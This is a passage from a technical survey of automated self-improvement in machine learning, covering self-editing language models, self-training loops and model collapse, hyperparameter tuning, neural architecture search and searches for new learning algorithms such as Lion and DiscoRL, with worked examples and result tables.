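SEAL, the system from *Self-Adapting Language Models*, has a language model write its own training material. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a *self-edit*, for example a list of statements that follow from the passage. A copy of the model trains on this text and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop trains the model to write more self-edits like those that produced the best-scoring copies. In an interview with MIT News, Adam Zweiger, one of SEAL's developers,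 compared the self-edit to a study sheet.

People still supply the passages, the questions with reference answers, the instruction to list implications, and the training method. Zweiger and colleagues tested the system on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, which learned either one passage at a time or 200 together.

| Training text | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
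| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After training in the outer loop, a small model wrote training text for itself that was about as effective as text from the much larger GPT-4.1, and more effective when there were many passages. The loop rewards the model for how much a copy of it learns from the text, so it trains a narrow version of the ability that recursive self-improvement requires.

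In a separate test on visual puzzles, the self-edit specified how to transform the example puzzles and what values to use for hyperparameters such as the learning rate. After training, 72.5% of self-edits (29 of 40) led to a correct answer, up from 20% before. But the test used only eight puzzles, all chosen because a human-designed configuration could solve them, and that configuration scored 100%.

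In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026), the model also wrote the instructions. It decided what kind of training text to produce and chose several hyperparameters, learning from a small archive of good and bad earlier instructions. Its accuracy peaked at 45.1%, compared with a best of 28% for the "list implications" instruction and 50.3% for a human instruction to rewrite the passage in several ways. The archive began with human-written instructions, and none of the model's own ever displaced the top two.

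### How long the gains last

The reported gains from these loops often end within a few rounds, though the loops can in principle run indefinitely. Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for four rounds on Qwen3 models of three sizes. They also used Google's Gemini model to check how many of the Solver's majority answers were correct.

| Round | Maths score, 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Correct labels, 4 billion |
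|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

For the largest model, 5.5 of the 6.5 points came in the first round. A separate check using OpenAI's GPT-4o gave higher label accuracy (79%, 69% and 63% over the first three rounds) but showed the same decline. As the Challenger learns to write harder questions, the Solver's majority answer is wrong more often, and the Solver then trains on those wrong answers.

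Wrong labels are only part of the explanation. In the third round, about half the labels were correct for both the smallest and the largest model, yet the smallest lost 2.1 points and the largest gained 0.6. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also reduces variety or amplifies a model's biases.

Cheong and colleagues measured such a loss of variety. The similarity among the instructions their model wrote within each round rose from 0.81 to 0.98 (1 means identical). Accuracy peaked at 45.1% and fell to 36.5% two rounds later. Even with the fixed human "rewrite" instruction, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 40.7% over four rounds of outer-loop training, while the rewrites got shorter. These runs left the original passage out of the training text. SEAL had included it, which Cheong and colleagues suggest may have helped keep the model stable.

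SEAL's gains levelled off after two rounds of the outer loop. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another, the model gradually forgot the earlier passages.

### Model collapse and real data

*Model collapse* occurs when models degrade over successive generations because each trains on the output of earlier ones. Chen and colleagues credit the best-known demonstration to a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, in which rare kinds of data disappeared first.

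Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose 1% of real examples are of a rare kind, and each generation trains on 100 examples from the generation before. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, the first 100 examples have a 37% chance of including none of the rare kind. If so, no later generation can produce it. The chance of losing the rare kind within ten generations exceeds 80%. Checking the labels wouldn't prevent the loss, because every example could be correct.

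The usual remedy is to keep real data in the training data. If the original 100 examples include a rare one and stay in every training set, the rare kind can't disappear from the data. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that practical systems don't have to use them. They add that nobody has established how much outside data is enough.

Several successors to R-Zero add outside data or tools. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger some human-written examples and trains the Solver on a mixture of human and synthetic tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives its proposer and solver an external search tool. In *Agent0* (2025), Xia, Zeng and colleagues add tools to the loop because they believe earlier systems could not exceed the model's own abilities.

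### Models that grade themselves

Creative writing and advice have no answer key, and a majority vote makes little sense for them. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) has a model write several responses to a request and score them, then trains it to prefer the ones it scored higher. Because the same model writes and scores the responses, training also changes how it scores. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also has the model compare its own judgements, and trains it to score responses better as well as write better ones.

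When a model grades its own writing, its errors in the two roles are related, so it may write something false and then reward it. Chen and colleagues cite research in which rewards based on a model's confidence most strongly reinforced the mistakes it was surest of. Huang and colleagues made a related comparison in R-Zero. When a single model served as both Challenger and Solver, label accuracy was 63% in the first round and 33% by the third, compared with 71% and 49% when the roles were separate. The mathematics score peaked after one round.

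Zweiger and colleagues argue that self-grading is limited by the model's current ability to judge, and they count SEAL's use of outside data as an advantage. But SEAL needs a set of questions for every passage, and they suggest that in a future version the model could write these questions itself. It would see the passage while writing them, which should make it a better grader, but errors in reading the passage could still affect both the training text and the test.

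A reliable evaluator doesn't guarantee stability either. Chen and colleagues describe experiments on code in which the share of problems solved on the first try rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward came from actually checking the answers.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a language model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its tries. In 100 independent tries, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once. Training that raises the rate to 80% greatly helps someone who asks once, but the model could already solve the problem. Researchers can therefore test for new abilities by giving the original and trained models many tries at each problem.

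Yue and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), using models trained on problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try, but the original models solved more when each had many. This suggests that training made the models favor solutions they could already find and lose some others. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, reported that after much longer training, a model could solve problems in some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many tries it had. Both studies used problems supplied from outside, so they are only indirect evidence about systems that write their own.

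Other findings fit both readings. Absolute Zero's coding model gained 15.2 points in mathematics without practising any. Zhao and colleagues think general reasoning carried over from code, but the model could also have already had the mathematical ability and learned to use it more consistently. Huang and colleagues found that a model trained with R-Zero and then on human-labelled problems scored 51.3 at best, against 49.0 for training on the human-labelled problems alone. R-Zero evidently added something that the labelled data did not, but it could still have been an improvement in reliability.

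AlphaZero is the clearest case of new ability, since it began with random moves and gradually became stronger than any human. After training on simpler plans, it became likely to find plans that the first network would almost never have found, and the search could then build on them. The same could happen in a language model if success on easier problems raised its chance of solving a hard one from one in a million to one in a hundred, which is often enough for the evaluator to start rewarding it. But this takes many rounds with a reliable evaluator, and R-Zero's largest model peaked after three rounds, with about half its labels wrong.

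## Searching over hyperparameters and network designs

Training changed the weights of Absolute Zero and R-Zero, but people still chose the learning rate, the size of the network and the number of rounds. Hyperparameter tuning uses a program to make choices like these, and *neural architecture search* uses one to design the network. In both cases people first define the options, and it has been hard to establish how much of the improvement comes from the search and how much from the people who defined them.

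### One problem inside another

Let w be a network's weights and λ its settings. Tuning looks for

min_λ L_val(w*(λ), λ), where w*(λ) = argmin_w L_train(w, λ).

The inner and outer loops can be written as two optimization problems. The inner problem minimizes L_train, the loss on the training set, and the outer problem minimizes L_val, the loss on the validation set. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) describes the outer loss as a proxy for error on new examples.

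*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) gives a small example with one weight, w, and one setting, λ. The training loss is (w − λ)² and the validation loss is λw − 2λ + 1. Training always ends at w = λ, which makes the validation loss (λ − 1)², so the best setting is λ = 1.

For a real network, nobody can write w*(λ) as a formula, so finding the validation loss for a single λ takes a training run, which may last hours or weeks. Tuning methods differ mainly in how they reduce the number or length of these runs.

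### Choosing which settings to try

*Grid search* lists a few values for each setting and tries every combination. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) mentions that the developers of a program for finding topics in documents tried 6 × 6 × 8 = 288 combinations of three settings. The number of combinations grows quickly as settings are added, and five values for each of 14 settings would require about six billion runs.

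*Random search* picks a random value for every setting. If only one of two settings matters, nine runs on a three-by-three grid test just three values of that setting, while nine random runs test nine. Sixty random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations, however many settings there are. The same calculation explains why 60 random tests were likely to find a toxic compound.

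Neither method learns from its earlier runs. *Bayesian optimisation* does, by fitting a *surrogate* to the results so far. This is a cheap statistical model that predicts the validation error of untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Snoek and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar errors. The program then needs a rule for choosing the next run, and *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) names *expected improvement* as the most common one:

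EI = σ[γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)], where γ = (f_best − μ)/σ.

Here f_best is the lowest error so far, μ is the predicted error and σ is the uncertainty of the prediction. Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve.

Suppose the lowest error so far is 10%. The surrogate predicts 9.5% for setting A, with an uncertainty of 0.5 points, and 10.5% for setting B, with an uncertainty of 2 points. Then γ is 1 for A and −0.25 for B, and the expected improvements are 0.54 and 0.57 points. The program tries B next because B could beat the current best by much more, even though its chance of doing so is only 40%, compared with 84% for A. After the run, the program refits the surrogate and chooses again.

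This closely resembles active learning, with a training run in place of a laboratory test. The surrogate also has its own settings. The model used by Snoek and colleagues has D + 3 of them for D hyperparameters, including one per hyperparameter to control how quickly the error can change as that hyperparameter varies. They averaged over many plausible values of these settings instead of using only the best-fitting ones. On a standard test problem, their program found the minimum in fewer than half as many evaluations as a rival method. People still chose the form of the surrogate and the range of each hyperparameter.

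### Stopping weak runs early

A bad setting is often evident long before training ends. *Successive halving* therefore trains every candidate briefly, drops the worst and trains the rest further. Despite the name, it can keep a third of the candidates each time instead of half. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) works through an example that starts with 81 random settings.

| Round | Settings in the race | Epochs for each | Total epochs |
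|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole race takes 405 epochs, or 297 if each survivor resumes where it stopped. Training all 81 settings for 81 epochs each would take 6,561.

Such a race may drop a setting that starts slowly but would have ended up best. A low learning rate, for example, can look poor after one epoch and good after 81. Hyperband therefore runs five races, called *brackets*, each using roughly the same amount of compute. The table shows the most aggressive bracket. The least aggressive trains five random settings for the full 81 epochs, which is plain random search.

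Li and colleagues tested Hyperband on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Hyperband found good settings more than ten times faster than the Bayesian methods they compared it with. On photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian methods were competitive, and one that also stopped weak runs early did better than Hyperband. Li and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 error of 15.0% from Snoek and colleagues, compared with 18% for the best human expert using the same network design. They could not reproduce the 15.0%, even after getting the settings from Snoek and colleagues.

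### Changing settings during a run

All these methods search for settings that stay fixed throughout training or follow a schedule written in advance. But the best learning rate at the start of a run is often too high later on. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that changes the settings during training. The program trains a population of networks side by side, each with its own settings, and compares their scores at intervals. In one version, a network in the bottom 20% copies the weights and settings of a random network in the top 20%. The program then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and training continues. Ten multiplications by 0.8 cut a learning rate to about a tenth, so repeated rounds of copying and adjustment can produce a whole schedule.

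On a set of navigation and memory tasks in a simulated 3D world, this method averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for random search using the same 40 networks. In English-to-German translation, where people had already tuned the settings heavily, it raised the test score from 22.30 to 22.65 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and arrived at a learning-rate schedule much like the hand-made one. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents with the final settings from the start, the agents performed worse, so changing the settings during training mattered.

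Copying whichever network is ahead is a greedy strategy. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that it can lower performance later in training and produce a worse final result than a good hand-tuned schedule. The translation result shows this doesn't always happen. Jaderberg and colleagues saw poorer and less consistent results with populations of ten or fewer.

Population-based training meets both working definitions given earlier. It uses a fixed procedure, with constant 20% thresholds and factors of 1.2 and 0.8, to search ranges that people chose. It also changes the settings that govern the rest of its own training.

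### Searching over network designs

A network's *architecture* is the set of operations it applies, their order and the connections between them. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) treats architecture search as a special case of hyperparameter tuning, with the same three parts: a search space of possible designs, a search method that proposes them, and an evaluation method that estimates how good each one is.

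*Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a review of 1,000 papers, credits the modern revival of the field to Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They used a neural network, called the *controller*, to build each design one choice at a time. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters, which are small pattern detectors that the network slides across an image. Each choice had four options, such as 24, 36, 48 or 64 for the number of filters. This gives 64 possible layers and about 10^27 designs for a 15-layer network, before counting the connections between layers.

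The program built each design, trained it for 50 epochs and measured its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. It used this accuracy, cubed, as a reward R for the controller, whose weights it changed in the direction

Σ_t ∇ log P(a_t | a_1, …, a_{t−1}) (R − b).

Here a_t is the controller's t-th choice and b is a running average of earlier rewards. The update made each of a design's choices more likely if the design's reward was above b, and less likely if it was below.

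After training 12,800 networks, Zoph and Le took the design with the best validation accuracy and tuned its learning rate and a few other settings by grid search. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for the best earlier design of a similar type. A newer network designed by humans reached 3.46% in the same comparison.

The search trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs. The review of 1,000 papers says the search lasted two weeks, while *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) says 28 days. It therefore used between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days.

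The controller was a learned improver, since its proposals got better with experience. But Zoph and Le fixed its update rule and its layout of two layers of 35 units. The controller designed image classifiers and never another controller. Yampolskiy classes architecture search as a weak form of self-improvement.

Zoph and colleagues later reduced the search to 2,000 GPU-days by having the controller design only a small block, or *cell*, to repeat throughout a network they laid out by hand. They searched on CIFAR-10, then stacked more copies of the best cell for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The resulting network reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published human design. Random search in the same space did only slightly worse than the trained controller, which Zoph and colleagues took as a sign that the space was well built.

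### Cheaper ways to score a design

Most of the computing in earlier searches went into training each network from scratch, measuring it once and discarding its weights. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, avoided this with *weight sharing*. Their method, ENAS, builds one large network that contains every design in the search space. Each possible operation has its own weights, and a candidate design is a path through the large network that uses the weights along it. The program alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller. A search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, which was less than a thousandth of the computing earlier searches used. The best image classifier ENAS found had 2.89% error.

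Sharing weights among designs makes each design's score less reliable, because the shared weights may not be the best ones for any single design. ENAS therefore uses them only to choose a design, which it then retrains from scratch.

DARTS, the method of Liu and colleagues, removed the controller as well. For each connection in the cell, people list the possible operations, and DARTS at first uses a blend of all of them. Operation o gets the share

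exp(α_o) / Σ_o' exp(α_o'),

where the numbers α are adjustable. If three operations have α values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. A choice from a menu has become a set of continuous numbers, so the program can improve it by small steps, as it does the weights. At the end it keeps the strongest operations, drops the others and retrains the resulting network from scratch.

Here α takes the place of λ in the two-level formula. Exact steps would require retraining the weights after every change to α, so DARTS approximates the retrained weights with a single training step. In the miniature example, this approximation with a step size of 0.5 leads to λ = 1, where the validation loss is 0. A program that ignores how the weight responds to the setting ends at λ = 2, where the loss is 1. This improvement isn't guaranteed for real networks, and Liu and colleagues knew of no proof that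 their method converges. On CIFAR-10, DARTS reached 2.76% error after a search of four GPU-days. Comparable results had previously taken 2,000 to 3,150 GPU-days.

### Comparisons with random search

In earlier papers, architecture search looked far better than random search partly because the random searches were so small. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with a single random design, and Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with 8 random designs on text and 24 on images. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computation as DARTS. They tested two versions of random search. One stopped weak designs early, which let it try more than 300 designs on text and more than 700 on images. The other trained shared weights on random designs, used those weights to score thousands more designs, and retrained the best.

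The table gives the error on CIFAR-10 and the *perplexity* on a collection of news text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Lower is better for both measures.

| Method | Image error | Text perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as run by Liu and colleagues | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
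| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 55.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

Random search with shared weights beat DARTS on text and came close on images. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the search with different random seeds, its text perplexity worsened to 56.5, so its lead there may have been luck. A human-designed network reached 54.4, better than every automated design in the comparison. On images, six runs of the random search averaged 2.92% error. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 architecture-search papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

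In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) examined the DARTS search space by training 214 random designs from it with the usual procedure. All scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10. The average was 97.03%, and the published DARTS result of 97.24% is within one standard deviation of it. When they replaced the set of operations with a deliberately poor one, accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed structure of the network mattered more than the operations the search selected.

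Yang and colleagues also ran eight search methods on five image datasets and compared each with random designs from its own search space. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched designs did worse on average than the random ones. The largest accuracy gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. Changing the training recipe, such as by training longer and altering the images in more ways, moved accuracy by more than 3 points. *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (2023) cites similar evidence that a good training recipe usually matters more than the search method.

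These results don't show that search is useless, because even a perfect search gains little when all the designs in a space are nearly equally good. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested progressively larger and harder spaces for image classification and object detection, and found large, realistic tasks on which efficient search did substantially better than random search. But beating older human designs by a wide margin is weak evidence for a search method if random designs from the same space achieve most of the same gain. In that case, the people who built the space and the training recipe deserve much of the credit.

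### A menu for the compounds

The compound program can also search a menu. Suppose again that only compounds 401 to 450 are toxic and that the chemist can run at most 60 tests. She tests 60 random compounds, using 40 for training and 20 for validation, and gives the program a menu of two classes of rules, "cut-off" and "interval".

Comparing intervals and cut-offs by training loss favors intervals. Every cut-off is also an interval with its upper end at 1,000, so the best interval fits the training data at least as well as the best cut-off, even when the true rule is a cut-off. The program therefore picks the best rule from each class on the training set and compares the two on the validation set.

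Suppose the 40 training results include two toxic compounds, numbers 412 and 437. The best cut-off rule predicts that no compound is toxic and makes two mistakes. The shortest interval that covers both compounds, 412 to 437, makes no mistakes. The two rules disagree only within this interval, so the validation set can separate them only if it includes one of the 24 untested compounds between 412 and 437. There is about a 40% chance that it does, in which case the interval scores better. Otherwise, the two rules tie.

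If "cut-off" were the only option, a toxic compound in the validation set would count against "none toxic", but the program would have nothing better to choose.

The validation compounds also need to be a random sample. *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) allows the training data to differ from the test data but assumes the validation data follow the same distribution as the test data. If the chemist had validated on the earlier binary search, which never tested a compound in the toxic band, the interval could not have outscored the alternatives.

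### Overfitting to the validation set

Luck can raise the best validation score much more in a search over thousands of options than in a choice between two. Suppose Zoph and Le's 12,800 networks all had a true accuracy of 94% and made independent errors. The best of them would have scored about 95.3% on 5,000 validation images by luck alone, though shared errors would make the effect smaller.

Zoph and Le computed the test error only once, for the final network. This avoids inflating the reported score, but the search may still have picked a lucky design over a better one. Retraining the finalists with new random seeds helps, and it is necessary because the seed can change how designs rank. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs twice with different seeds, accuracy changed by only 0.13 points on average, but the correlation between the two rankings was 0.48 (1 would mean identical rankings).

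Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, analysed tuning methods that, like DARTS, adjust settings in small steps. They proved that adding penalties to both the inner and the outer problem can reduce overfitting to the validation set. Another precaution is to select on one measure and report another. Jaderberg and colleagues did this when they tuned image generators, to avoid overfitting the reported measure.

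### Large language models

Training a leading language model costs too much to repeat for each setting, so developers tune small models and use the same settings for large ones. This works only if what is best for the small model is also best for the large one. Yang and colleagues found that this is often not true of architectures. When they trained 32 designs with a different number of cells, some moved by as many as 18 places in the ranking.

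Learning rates have a similar problem, because the best value in an ordinary network shifts as the layers get wider. In *Tensor Programs V*, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues (2022) scale the starting weights and learning rates with the width of each layer so that the best value stays nearly constant. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model. The researchers derived the scaling rule from theory, then searched for settings with that rule fixed.

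Older methods are still in everyday use. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains successive halving and Hyperband to economists, using the same example of 81 settings. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) cites architecture searches for medical imaging and small devices, as well as LLaMA-NAS, a search for efficient language-model designs.

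Some searches also use language models. *CoLLM-NAS* (2025) uses several of them together to guide an architecture search, and *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) uses one to design new networks. Researchers differ over how much freedom to give the model. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) limits it to a supporting role, while *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) studies an agent that carries out the research itself. Other searches assemble whole learning algorithms, not just architectures.

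An agent that writes code can try any design it can program, so it doesn't need a menu of four filter sizes. This freedom doesn't guarantee a better result. In the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, an agent that could rewrite the training code only tied with a conventional search over 14 settings. The freedom also doesn't make the search recursive, because a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without recursion, as Luo and colleagues point out. An architecture search would come closer to recursion if the networks it designed ran the next search, and ran it better than the old controller did.

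## Searching for new learning algorithms

Zoph and Le's controller designed 12,800 networks, and all of them learned by the same method, which people had written. The simplest method of this kind is gradient descent, which updates each weight by the rule

w ← w − ηg.

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the training loss rises as the weight w increases, and η is the learning rate. A tuning program can change η, while a search for learning algorithms can also change the formula, the loss used to compute g, or the whole training program.

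*AI4AI-Bench* also distinguishes hyperparameters, which are numbers that the training algorithm takes as given, from algorithmic changes, which rewrite the loss or the update. The paper argues that if recursive self-improvement is to compound, most of the gain must come from algorithmic changes, because every later training run can use a better rule. One example is Adam, a 2014 update rule that gives each weight its own step size and is still in everyday use.

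### Learning to learn

In *meta-learning*, the inner loop learns a task, and the outer loop uses results from many tasks to change how the inner loop learns. In the two-level formula, λ can then stand for a network's starting weights or the update rule.

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning, 2017) keeps gradient descent and searches for good starting weights. From a shared start w, it takes a training step on each task i,

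w_i = w − α∇L_i(w),

and then adjusts w to reduce the total loss after those steps, Σ_i L_i(w_i). Suppose a model has one weight and two tasks, with losses w² and 0.1(w − 10)², and α is 0.5. The start with the lowest total loss is about 0.9. One step from there solves the first task but leaves a loss of 6.7 on the second. If the model starts at 10 instead, one step solves the first task, and the second needs no step at all. MAML therefore prefers 10, although the model does very badly on the first task before it adapts.

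A *learned optimiser* replaces the formula for the step with a trained model. In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a small neural network that takes a weight's gradients and outputs the change to that weight. The outer loop adjusted this network to minimise the loss over a whole training run. Because the same network handled every weight separately, it could train models of different sizes. It beat hand-designed rules on problems like those it had learned from. But it stopped working when the units in the model being trained applied a function with a sharp bend to their inputs instead of a smooth one.

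VeLO, a Google project from 2022, tried to overcome this by training on a much wider range of tasks. The training took about 4,000 TPU-months, or more than 300 years on one of Google's AI chips. Its developers found that VeLO needed no learning rate and usually trained models faster than Adam did with a tuned learning rate. It did worse on models and training runs much larger than those it had learned from. A group that re-evaluated it in 2023 found that one critical setting did need tuning for each problem, and that VeLO wasn't reliably faster or better than its competitors.

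### Evolving programs

The update rule in VeLO is a neural network, which is hard for people to read. *Symbolic search* looks instead for a rule written as an ordinary program. AutoML-Zero, a 2020 system from Google, started with empty programs that had three parts: one to set up the memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. It filled these parts with elementary operations, such as adding two vectors. At each step, it picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them, made a random change to the copy and discarded the oldest program in the population. It scored each program by training it on small image-classification tasks and testing it on held-out images.

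The search reinvented a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent, then added refinements such as rescaling the gradients and averaging the weights over time. When given few training examples, it evolved a way of adding noise that resembled dropout, a standard protection against overfitting. Engineers already knew most of these techniques, but nobody had supplied them to the search as ready-made options.

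In 2023, Google researchers used a similar search to find an optimiser called Lion. They started from AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step. Lion keeps a running average m of past gradients and updates each weight in three steps:

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η[sign(c) + λw]

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g.

The sign function gives 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and λ controls the shrinking. β₁ and β₂ are usually 0.9 and 0.99. Suppose m is 0.02 and a new gradient of −0.1 points the other way. Then c is 0.018 − 0.010 = 0.008, which is still positive, so the weight falls by η (ignoring the shrinking). A gradient of −0.2 would make c negative, and the weight would rise by η. The size of c doesn't matter, so every weight moves the same distance. Lion also stores only one running average per weight, whereas Adam stores two.

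Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to 2 points and cut the computation for one kind of pretraining by up to a factor of five. On language models, it did about as well as Adam or slightly better. Sign-based steps and running averages of gradients were both old ideas, but Lion's combination of them, with two averaging rates, was new.

People supplied more than the starting program for Lion. The search scored candidates on small tasks and eventually favoured programs that did well only on those tasks, so the researchers tested the finalists on larger ones. They also removed redundant lines from the winner by hand. Luo and colleagues list this kind of overfitting to the evaluator as a general risk for digital self-improvement.

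Other researchers have applied symbolic search to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) searched over formulas for the loss. Starting from scratch, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a decades-old method in which a program corrects its prediction of future reward using its own later predictions. A search that started from DQN, the algorithm DeepMind used to teach programs to play Atari games, found two variants that worked well on tasks not used in the search, including Atari games. The variants behaved much like methods that people had recently designed to stop DQN from overestimating future rewards.

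### Reinforcement learning rules learned from games

The designer of a reinforcement learning algorithm must choose what the agent should predict, as well as the step size. Most algorithms have the agent predict future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) left this choice to the search, which produced a rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) with its own alternative to the usual reward prediction. The rule was learned only from toy environments, such as small grid worlds, but could then train agents to play Atari games with some success.

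*Discovered Policy Optimisation* took a more cautious approach, keeping the framework of an existing family of algorithms and learning one function inside it. The researchers then studied the learned function and wrote a formula that captured its behaviour, so the result was an ordinary algorithm that people could read. They said searches with minimal built-in structure had been unsuccessful until then.

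DeepMind's DiscoRL is the strongest evidence that a search with less structure can succeed. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe a large population of agents, each playing its own game. Each agent's network outputs its choice of action and extra predictions with no assigned meaning. A *meta-network* shared by all the agents takes their actions, rewards and predictions as input and produces targets for their outputs. Each agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets, then keeps playing.

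The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. The outer loop calculates how a slight change to each of the meta-network's weights would affect the agents' later rewards, then adjusts those weights to increase reward. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch. The system can run hundreds of agents in parallel.

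Oh and colleagues discovered the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They tested it on ProcGen, which generates new levels of simple games, and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks, neither of which they had used to discover the rule. They then added both collections to the training set to discover a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on three more games: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a complex dungeon game; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

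According to the accompanying *Nature* paper, agents trained with Disco57 averaged 13.86 on Atari, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The average excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This was better than every existing rule, but the agents played the same 57 games that shaped the rule, so results on other games are better evidence that it generalises. On ProcGen, Disco57 beat the published results of established methods, including MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. On NetHack, it would have placed third among more than 40 teams in a 2021 competition, without using special knowledge of the game.

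Oh and colleagues also found that the discovered predictions tracked upcoming events, such as large rewards and moments when the agent would become less certain what to do, although no one had specified that the agents should predict these events.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tested Disco103 with agents that had small networks and read short lists of numbers instead of screen images. The agents trained for 4 million steps, compared with 200 million in DeepMind's Atari tests. Gaspard also used DiscoRL's method to learn a new rule, GREMLIN, from 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The table gives the average final score of five agents on each task.

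| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 trailed DQN, by then about a decade old, on four of the six tasks. The most striking result was on Breakout, where agents using Disco103 did hardly better than agents using an untrained rule, even though Breakout was one of the games used to discover Disco103. This is weak evidence about DiscoRL at full scale, because the test used only five agents per task and one learning rate for all the learned rules. But it does suggest that whether a learned rule works depends on the agent's size, the form of its input and the length of training, as well as on the game.

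GREMLIN improved on the untrained rule in all six tasks but did not beat DQN in any of them. It came much closer on four unseen games from the artificial family it was trained on, closing 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. Gaspard trained the rule on about 225 million steps of experience, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57, so GREMLIN may have needed more training, more varied games or both.

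### AlphaEvolve and Google's own computing

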